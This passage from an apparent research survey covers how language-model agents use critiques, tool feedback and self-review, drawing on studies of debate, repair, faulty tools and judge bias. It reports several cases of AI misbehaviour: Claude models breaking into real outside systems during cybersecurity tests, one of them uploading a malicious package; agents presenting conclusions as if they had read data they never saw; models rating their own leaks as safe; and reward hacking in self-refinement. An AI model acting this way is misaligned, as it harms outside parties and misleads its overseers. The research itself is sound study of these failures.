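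The simulator confirmed that each action was possible but did not show whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. The agent had to judge its own progress and sometimes judged badly. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, but plain retries found a valid plan for four of them.

### Debate and voting

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. Voting outperformed debate in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which was early evidence that the exchange might add little. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for this and attributes most of the gains from debate to the majority vote.

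Let p_t be an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, expressed as a probability. In the paper's model, each agent shifts its belief towards the answers it reads and gives every neighbour equal weight. If an agent's belief matches the average belief of its neighbours, then

E[p_{t+1} | all rounds up to t] = p_t

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Any single agent may move towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected change is zero.

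A simpler case shows why the gain in accuracy comes from the vote. Five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. Now suppose that, before voting, each agent independently picks one of the five at random and adopts its answer. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the copying adds noise, and the vote is right only about 64% of the time.

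The result depends on the agents having no way to recognise better answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that two changes can help. More varied first answers raise the chance that the debate starts with a right one. If agents also give confidence scores that correlate with being right, and others weight answers by those scores, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

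### Where repair works and where it stalls

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tracked how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired programs on four sets of programming problems in Python and Java. The first revision produced 53% of the total gain. By then, the share of tests passed was already 46 percentage points higher for programs that were eventually repaired than for the others.

Recovery was 36 times as likely when another of the model's initial programs for the same task had passed. This agrees with what Olausson and colleagues saw in older models and suggests that repair mostly succeeded on tasks where a fresh program might also have passed. Repair can therefore raise the average pass rate while rarely solving tasks that the model couldn't have solved with a fresh program.

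Many of the failures involved no real revision. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same for ten attempts when the prompt contained only the critique, and about 49% did when it contained the full history of revisions. The full history didn't improve recovery overall, and on the hardest set it lowered recovery by 7.5 points. These percentages combine three models, and GPT-4 may contribute disproportionately to them.

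*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests that small models may repeat a failed tool call because the call and its error message are in the prompt. It measured how likely six models were to write a particular call before and after the call and its error message were added to the prompt. All six were more likely to write the call afterwards. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with none before it was added.

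The researchers also tested a version in which the observation gave no hint of failure, to separate the effect of the call's text from that of the error message. The call's text accounted for most of the effect. The models could sometimes interpret the error, but their tendency to copy the call was stronger. If larger models behave similarly, a harness may work better by describing a failed action than by reproducing it in full.

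Researchers could test what a critique adds by extending the experiment proposed for unaided review, which already includes fresh attempts and revision after a verdict with no explanation. They would add one condition with the real critique and one with a critique written for another problem, and give every condition the same token budget. The mismatched critique would show whether any comment helps simply by prompting a different answer. The clearest evidence that the real critique helps would be that it keeps outperforming the other conditions as the budget grows, especially on tasks where fresh attempts almost never succeed.

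### Feedback Friction: giving models correct advice

When critiques help little, it may be because they are poor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Feedback Friction* by using feedback from a model that had access to the answer.

A solver model attempts a problem. If the attempt is wrong, a feedback model reads it, the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution, then writes advice. A filter masks the final answer if the advice contains it. The solver tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. This continues for up to ten rounds and stops at the first correct answer, so the corruption rate is zero.

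The experiment used three grades of feedback. The lowest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver wrote advice for its next attempt after seeing the correct answer and any worked solution. For the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the advice from the same material.

Even with the highest grade of feedback, every solver levelled off below its ceiling. Most of the progress came in the first two to four rounds. The best-performing models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below their ceilings on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest solver, began at around 50% on AIME, compared with 20% to 35% for the others, but it also stopped well below its ceiling.

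The ceiling is the accuracy of an ideal solver that takes up all the feedback it receives. It can be below 100% because some of the feedback was wrong or unclear. The paper prints no formula, but it refers to a sorting of the problems that remained unsolved. OpenAI's o4-mini read those attempts and assigned each failure to feedback resistance, faulty feedback or another cause. If A_10 is the accuracy after ten rounds and q is the share of unsolved problems assigned to resistance, the description implies

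ceiling ≈ A_10 + q × (1 − A_10)

If a solver reached 90% and resistance caused 65% of its remaining failures, its ceiling would be 96.5%. The table gives q for the two versions of Claude 3.7.

| Tasks | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 64.6% | 62.8% |

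Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time in a sample of 50 errors per task. The estimated ceiling still depends on what counts as resistance, which includes more than ignoring advice.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. The feedback explained that the boundary follows the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners. Scout restated this correctly but couldn't do the geometry that followed, so it drew the wrong region and answered 1/4 again.

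Another example asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Scout chose wheat and repeated that choice after the feedback. But the feedback only hinted that another cereal came first and gave no fact that favoured one. Scout's answer is also defensible, since Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat spread in Mexico before the well-known rice varieties of the 1960s. Counting this as a failure to use good feedback makes the ceiling look too high.

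The multiple-choice errors are harder to attribute to missing knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick, told only whether each answer was correct, reached about 86% accuracy by the tenth round. On the other 14% of questions, it must have repeated options that the prompt already marked as wrong, and avoiding those requires no scientific knowledge.

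### Better feedback and stubborn answers

The content of feedback mattered in these experiments. All conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so the gain from GPT-4.1 mini's advice over a bare verdict came from its content. The table shows that gain in percentage points after the final round.

| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
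| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA with the better feedback. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 26.7 points means eight more problems solved, though all three models gained at least that much. The feedback came from a model that had read the solution, and even with the final answer masked, the intermediate steps still provide plenty of help. An agent in ordinary use would rarely get feedback this good.

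Jiang and colleagues tried to find out why models kept their wrong answers. Familiarity with the subject didn't explain it, since a topic's popularity on Wikipedia showed no consistent relation to improvement. The length of the calculation didn't explain it either, because Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The questions also weren't consistently hard across models. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, only 6.9% went unsolved by all three.

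At first the researchers also listed overconfidence among the causes they had ruled out. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reverses this and reports that confidence predicts resistance. The measure is semantic entropy. The researchers sampled 50 responses, grouped them by final answer and calculated

H = −Σ P_i × ln P_i

where P_i is the probability of group i. If all 50 responses agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 0.69. Where H was near zero, feedback corrected almost none of the errors. At higher values it corrected 40% to 80% of them.

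The measurement itself partly produces this relation, because the researchers took the 50 samples with the feedback already in the prompt. A low value for a wrong answer therefore means that the solver kept giving that answer after reading the correction, so the measure describes resistance to feedback more than it explains it. A different measure, based on the probability of the words in the first answer, predicted accuracy well but improvement poorly.

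What a model said about the feedback did not predict what it did next. When asked, solvers said in more than 95% of cases that they understood the feedback, and in more than 96% that they would update their view. If a harness asks an agent to confirm a correction, the reply is therefore very little evidence that the agent will act on it.

Raising the randomness of the solver's output from round to round made little difference. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried helped more, but the solver still fell short of the ceiling. Part of that gain came from ruling out repeats, which would help even a solver that ignored the feedback.

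### Evidence from later studies

Later studies are more favourable but don't contradict this one. *RefineBench* (2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 subjects, with a checklist for grading each answer. Over five rounds, most models improved substantially when they were told what to fix, but little when they had to find the faults themselves. Reasoning models also struggled to revise unaided, because they kept fixing aspects they had already addressed.

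*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how the same model revises the same flawed response with and without a user's comment. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem the comment described.

| Responses and reviser | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately corrupted responses, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately corrupted responses, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
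| Naturally occurring cases, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Naturally occurring cases, small model | 26% | 53% |

The comment helped in every case. The large model gained less because it found most of the faults on its own. After a user pointed out the natural problems, the large model still left 11% of them unresolved, and the small model left 47%. The tasks differ too much from AIME or GPQA to show whether resistance to feedback has declined since Claude 3.7. The repeated programs in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggest that some resistance remained in models from late 2025.

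An experiment could test whether agents fail to use a correction or are unable to carry it out. Researchers could take problems that a current agent still gets wrong after correct feedback, then give a fresh copy the same correction as part of the original task, without the failed attempts. If the fresh copy succeeds, the earlier attempts hindered the agent. If it also fails, the agent probably lacks the skill to complete the solution. The researchers would also have to check whether the agent changed the step that the feedback criticised, since a revision can fix that step and go wrong later.

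### Evidence that contradicts the prompt

In these experiments, agents were told that their answer was wrong, but in practice, agents often have to notice for themselves that an observation contradicts their assumptions. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

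Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The models continued to act on the false prompt even though their observations were accurate.

This case differs from *Feedback Friction* because a good simulation is supposed to look real, so realistic details are weak evidence against a direct statement that the system is simulated. The models erred partly because they were not cautious enough, since attacking a real system does far more harm than needlessly pausing a simulated one. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for the evaluator METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information.

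## What happens when the environment's feedback is wrong?

Agents can trust false feedback too readily, even though they sometimes resist feedback that is correct. Environment signals can be false even though they don't come from the model. For example, a search engine can return an outdated page, or a database can return the wrong customer's record. Reflexion's agent had a similar problem when it relied on faulty tests it had written itself.

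### Kinds of faulty feedback

| Fault | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A search service times out, or a report arrives cut off halfway | Usually an error message or an obvious gap |
| Irrelevant | A request for Beijing's weather returns Tokyo's | A normal reply about the wrong thing |
| Stale | A stock count leaves out this morning's sales | A normal reply that used to be right |
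| False | A sales table attaches the highest revenue to the wrong shop | A normal reply that was never right |

A fault is silent if nothing in the reply signals a problem. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of the failures on a set of airline customer-service tasks were silent. The final database was wrong, but no tool had raised an error. A cancellation tool, for example, may accept any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's rules forbid.

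Error messages can also be wrong. If a payment goes through just before the connection fails, the agent sees a timeout, tries again and pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents became more reliable when the harness checked whether an action had already taken effect before repeating it.

An agent that can see a fault may not tell the user about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which the researchers removed the tool for reading financial-aid applications. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used other tools and presented their conclusions as if they had read the application. Five other models, including GPT-5.5, correctly declined to substitute another tool.

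### When a false tool is worse than none

Comparing an agent's scores when it gets good tool results and when it gets bad ones shows how much damage the bad results do, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the loop, prompt and available actions the same and changing only the observations.

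The agent followed ReAct's cycle and had up to eight steps to search Wikipedia pages and submit an answer. In the faithful condition, the search returned real evidence. In the misleading condition, it returned paragraphs from other pages supplied with the question. In the third, it returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what its model had learned in training.

The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

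| Task and model | Faithful results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fever, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, performance was worse with the misleading tool than with no tool. The false calculator results were typically off by about 10%, and repeating a calculation returned the same wrong number.

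These scores also give a rough idea of how reliable a tool must be to be worth using. Suppose that a share q of tasks gets faithful results throughout and the rest get misleading ones. If S is the average score in each condition, the tool helps when

q > (S_none − S_misleading) / (S_faithful − S_misleading)

On HotpotQA, the threshold for tool reliability is 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o needs a more reliable tool because it already knows more of the answers, so it gains less from good evidence and loses more from bad evidence.

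The agents probably believed what they read less often than the lowest scores suggest. When given misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. Random guessing on Fever would be right at least a third of the time, so a score of 11% suggests that the agent often gave no answer or consistently chose a wrong one.

In another test, closer to an ordinary search error, the search returned only distractors, which are pages on related topics that don't contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no evidence.

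### One false result or many

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, did much better when the first search returned a distractor but later searches worked normally. It scored 39.1, less than 6 points below its score when all search results were faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also compared corrupting only the first search result with corrupting all of them. GPT-4o largely withstood a single false result, but its performance collapsed when false results continued. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first false result caused a large share of the total damage. This is hard to reconcile with the model's recovery to 39.1, but the comparison used a different measure of success, so the effect of one early error on this model remains uncertain.

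A prompt warning the agent that search results might be unreliable helped only a little, raising HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points when 30% to 70% of the results were corrupted. The warning provided no new evidence, so an agent that rejected a false page still had to know the answer or find it elsewhere. Agents that expressed doubt also didn't necessarily act on it, and attempts that began with more hedging were more likely to fail.

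### Newer models also accept false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the same weakness in models much newer than Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, which date from 2024. They rewrote search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each gave the false answer about half the time.

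Trusting a search result about current events is often sensible, so that figure alone doesn't show poor judgement. But these models also adopted the false answer in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered the question correctly without searching.

Some agents repeated errors even after they had detected a problem. When a code-execution tool returned altered numbers, two Qwen reasoning models often repeated them in their answers. In 88% to 96% of those cases, the models' reasoning mentioned a conflict, and in 64% to 73% it contained the correct value. Across the 14 models in the main experiment, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or calculation result included a warning to the user.

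Whether models accepted a false calculation also seemed to depend on how they received it. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The models could call a tool in only some of these conditions, so the difference may not be due to trust in the tool alone.

### AgentPerturb: faults in what the agent is told

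Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, studied faults in four inputs:

- the user's request
- the written procedures for the task
- the context carried over from earlier work
- the tool contract, which lists the tools and explains how to call them

For each input, they removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect. They applied the 12 resulting faults to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents, which gives partial credit, covers banking, consulting and law. Toolathlon, which is graded pass or fail, covers work across software applications. Every task remained solvable, although the agent sometimes had to ask the user for missing information.

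| Model | APEX-Agents, normal → faulty | Toolathlon, normal → faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Each benchmark has only 25 tasks, so one task is worth 4 points and small differences between models mean little.

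In one example, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would create. The correct method was to subtract the price multiple paid for the target from the buyer's multiple, 17.1, and multiply the difference by the target's earnings. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes but left it in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and reported the purchase price, $2,097 million, instead of the correct answer, $5,871.6 million.

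This experiment gives only indirect evidence about environment feedback, because none of its 12 faults falsifies the result of a tool call. Nine are in instructions or context, and three are in the tool contract.

The tool-contract faults still suggest why silent errors are dangerous. For Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points. According to one false description, a tool could read only certain file types. The tool still worked and raised no error, so nothing prompted the agent to question the description. A missing tool is easier to notice, and the agent can look for a substitute. However, each figure comes from 19 cases, so the difference amounts to about three tasks.

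Xu and colleagues also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a faulty task after completing the normal version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The 27 cases don't show how often the model notices faults in general, because the sample excludes every attempt in which the model noticed a fault and recovered.

### AgentNoiseBench: faults in tool results

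*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to tool results in customer-service, everyday-services and search tasks. The faults were failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong information, misleading content and irrelevant padding. In separate runs, it made users' messages ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise difficult. A language model wrote the faults, following a prompt designed to lower the score of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so the test is probably harsher than ordinary use.

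Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% across 24 models and two sources of trouble, faulty tools and difficult users. Faulty tools did more damage. GPT-5.2's customer-service score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with faulty tools, but only to 0.72 with difficult users. The researchers suggest that a model can often guess what a confused user means, but can't work out what a database contains without access to it.

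Failed calls were the most harmful tool fault, while incomplete and padded replies did less harm. For most models, faults in the middle of a task did more damage than those near the start or end, possibly because an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because reasoning models sometimes build elaborate explanations around false information. But in their customer-service tests with faulty tools, most of the models they tested with and without reasoning lost less of their score with it on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 22% with reasoning on and 32% with it off.

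### ToolMaze: recovering from a fault

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that measures how well agents recover from tool faults. It has 400 tasks that chain simulated tools, and many can be completed in more than one way. A faulty tool returns either an error message or a normal-looking but wrong result, and it does so either once or every time. The agent must retry after a temporary fault, find another route around a permanent one, or stop if no other route exists.

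The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

This helps explain why failed calls could be so harmful in AgentNoiseBench even though they are easy to see. An error message is most useful when the agent can simply try again. If the tool stays broken, the agent also has to find another way to do the task.

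ToolMaze's silent faults, such as negative prices and bookings confirmed without a booking number, were meant to be obvious to a careful reader. Agents would probably recover even less often from a wrong but believable price.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four types of fault.

| Model | No faults | Faults, standard prompt | Faults, prompt with warning |
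|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |

The warning helped much more on ToolMaze than the sceptical prompt did on HotpotQA. ToolMaze's faults were detectable, and the agent could usually do something about them. The warning also told the agent to check whether results made sense and to stop if no approach worked. The standard prompt told it to complete every part of the task and never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge, which may explain some of the failures without the warning.

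### Training with faulty tools

Reinforcement learning usually uses environments where the tools work. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a mixture of normal attempts at each task and attempts with faults introduced, affecting both the tools and the simulated users.

The method compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of normal attempts and 20% of those with a fault. Pooling all the attempts would mostly reward those without faults. Comparing the two groups separately also rewards the agent for handling a fault better than it did in other attempts with faults.

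Training begins without faults. The method makes faults harder and more common whenever the success rate with them comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without them. At most half of the attempts include faults. The table shows the percentage of food-delivery tasks that Qwen3-8B completed.

| Training | Tested with faults | Tested without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Normal attempts only | 16.0 | 21.3 |
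| Faults in every attempt | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Mixed attempts, increasing difficulty | 21.5 | 22.3 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing attempts with and without faults, while putting faults in every attempt worked worse than putting them in none. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, also improved. Its score on shop customer-service tasks with faults rose from 37.7% with the underlying training method to 43.2% with mixed attempts, still well below the 60.3% it scored when nothing went wrong.

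The training faults resembled those in the test, and the combined scores don't show which faults the agent learned to handle. It may have got better at dealing with outages without learning to recognise believable errors. When Yang and colleagues trained models to resist false search results, the most successful method reduced acceptance of those results by at most 4.7 points, and it also lowered that model's accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

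### Checking another source

Another remedy is to check a suspicious result before using it. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The models then adopted false calculations 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%, and false search answers 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. Their accuracy barely dropped when the tools were right. A further search is a weak check if it returns the same false answer. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge cut adoption of false search answers further, to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

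A check works best when its errors are independent of the errors it is meant to catch. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. Three agent frameworks using a GPT model had success rates between 92% and 99% without faults. The altered results lowered those rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

When only the tool's first result was false, a second attempt helped even when agents weren't told to check anything, because the tool now worked. But when later results could also be false, agents sometimes checked their answer and still reached the wrong conclusion.

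A second model can also check the agent's claims against the tools' output. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that this reduced invented answers and increased correct recovery after tool failures. The monitor can catch a claim that no tool result supports, but if the tool result is false, the monitor, like the agent, needs another source to detect the error.

### A reliable fallback

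Rejecting a false result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that sampled two results for each search and blocked both unless they were similar enough. It blocked every corrupted result, but with 70% of results corrupted, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA score by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8.

Much of the difference seems to depend on what the model already knew. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without tools, the filter protected correct answers from false evidence and raised the success rate by 27.4 points. On the other questions, the filter couldn't provide the missing answers, and the success rate barely changed (−1.3 points).

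A good fallback therefore depends on the task. An agent could use the model's memory for a well-known fact, but for a bank balance it could check another record or report that the balance is unavailable.

### Would more capable models solve the problem?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable models are more robust. In AgentPerturb, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the link between capability and robustness across all ten models was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its APEX-Agents score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although the two were only one point apart on a general capability index.

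Among six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. The models came from several developers and differed in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

A better test would compare successive models from the same developer in the same loop, with faithful, false and absent results. The false results should be believable, the prompt should not warn about them, and the agent should have an independent source to consult. Without that source, even an excellent model may be unable to tell a false number from a true one. The test would also need many tasks with faithful results, so that an agent couldn't do well by distrusting everything.

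Greater capability alone would be enough to handle wrong feedback if the newest models did at least as well with a tool that returns false results as with no tool, and still benefited fully from an accurate one. If they needed a warning or special training to do this, developers would have to keep providing those safeguards.

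## What happens when author and critic are the same model?

When one copy of a model critiques another copy's work, the critic may share the author's errors because both have the same weights. If the author misreads the task, the critic may misread it in the same way and approve the result. Similarly, an agent that checks a faulty tool by calling it again may get the same false answer twice.

Suppose a model calculates the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3 instead of 2.5, and writes a function that returns 3 for this list. When the same model reviews the function, it works out that the output is 3, which matches its own wrong answer, so it finds nothing to correct. More copies of the model would probably approve the function too.

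### What agreement is worth

Suppose the author and the critic each misread 10% of requirements, and each requirement can be misread in only one way. The critic objects whenever its reading differs from the author's. The table shows the result for 1,000 requirements.

| | Independent misreadings | Identical misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Author's errors that the critic catches | 90 | 0 |
| Author's errors that the critic approves | 10 | 100 |
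| Correct work that the critic objects to | 90 | 0 |
| Share of approved work that is right | 98.8% | 90% |

Suppose 90% of the author's work is right, and the critic misreads the task in exactly the same way as the author. The critic then approves everything, including the errors, so 90% of the approved work is right, the same share as before the review. Its approval is therefore no evidence that a piece of work is correct. The critic can still seem reliable because it never objects to correct work.

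Actual models lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim from their error rates, p_1 and p_2, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

P(both wrong) = p_1 p_2 + ρ√(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2))

If the author and critic are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and 10% of the time when ρ is 1. In one set of measurements on open models, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family. At that correlation, both models would be wrong 4.2% of the time, about four times as often as if their errors were independent. The errors of two copies of one model are presumably even more correlated.

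Errors also overlap between models from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so better models won't necessarily make better critics of one another.

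### Self-preference

A model that misreads something as author can misread it the same way as critic, even when it doesn't know who wrote the work. Other biases depend on authorship. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text when comparing several. Self-attribution bias is its tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the action appears as its own earlier turn in the conversation.

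In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model on a panel ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the rest of the panel did. The size of the effect depended on the measure. One judge ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, yet gave them lower scores than the other judges did, presumably because it marked everything strictly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers when checking them against a rubric, and that the bias was stronger when they recognised the text as their own.

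A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may be unable to tell which is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favours the substitute just as often, its mistake doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. On average, uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

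Some models still showed a real bias towards their own answers. On one set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers 22.9 percentage points more than it favoured the substitutes, and for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 6.8 points. Self-preference is smaller than early studies suggested, at least in these older models. It matters most when a harness asks a model to choose between its own draft and one it didn't write.

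### Self-attribution bias

Even when a critic reviews a single draft, with no other to compare it with, its verdict can depend on where the draft appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In their code-correctness experiment, a model received a real software issue with the relevant files and wrote a patch (a proposed code change). It then rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the project's own tests to check whether it worked. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible mistakes would be common.

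They compared three ways of asking for the rating:

- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in the user's message.
- In a later turn, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and the rating in one response.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

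The model's ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a passing one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and then 11%. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave these ratings, so the exact figures are best treated as one model's result. The bias appeared in all ten models, though not in every setting.

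The inflation was mostly in the ratings of wrong code. Because failing patches gained more than passing ones, a developer can't fully restore the lost accuracy by raising the pass mark. That would have worked if every rating had risen by the same amount, since the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

Ordinary tests of a critic can miss this problem. AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the patch came from another model but appeared in the critic's earlier turn. A developer who tests a critic on stored examples from elsewhere could therefore conclude that it works well, then find that it does worse on its own code. The blind spot Tsui found, by contrast, appeared even when the researcher had inserted the errors.

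In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Khullar and colleagues also varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget and found no consistent change in the bias.

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch, or that another model had, made little difference, typically moving its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas that models had picked from a list. On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and sets labelled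 "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had picked them. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own sets once the researchers had controlled for quality and strictness.

The two results differ less than they seem to, because 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is also a small shift. Labels may also matter more for story ideas, where a judge has less evidence to use than with code. Either way, removing the author's name won't prevent bias in a critic that can see the work in its own earlier turn.

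### Rising scores without better work

When a critic's judgments guide revision, a small bias in them can build up from round to round. In an early demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024). In each of five rounds, one copy of the model scored each essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same rubric.

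The judge's scores rose while the human scores eventually fell. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the gap was smaller and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

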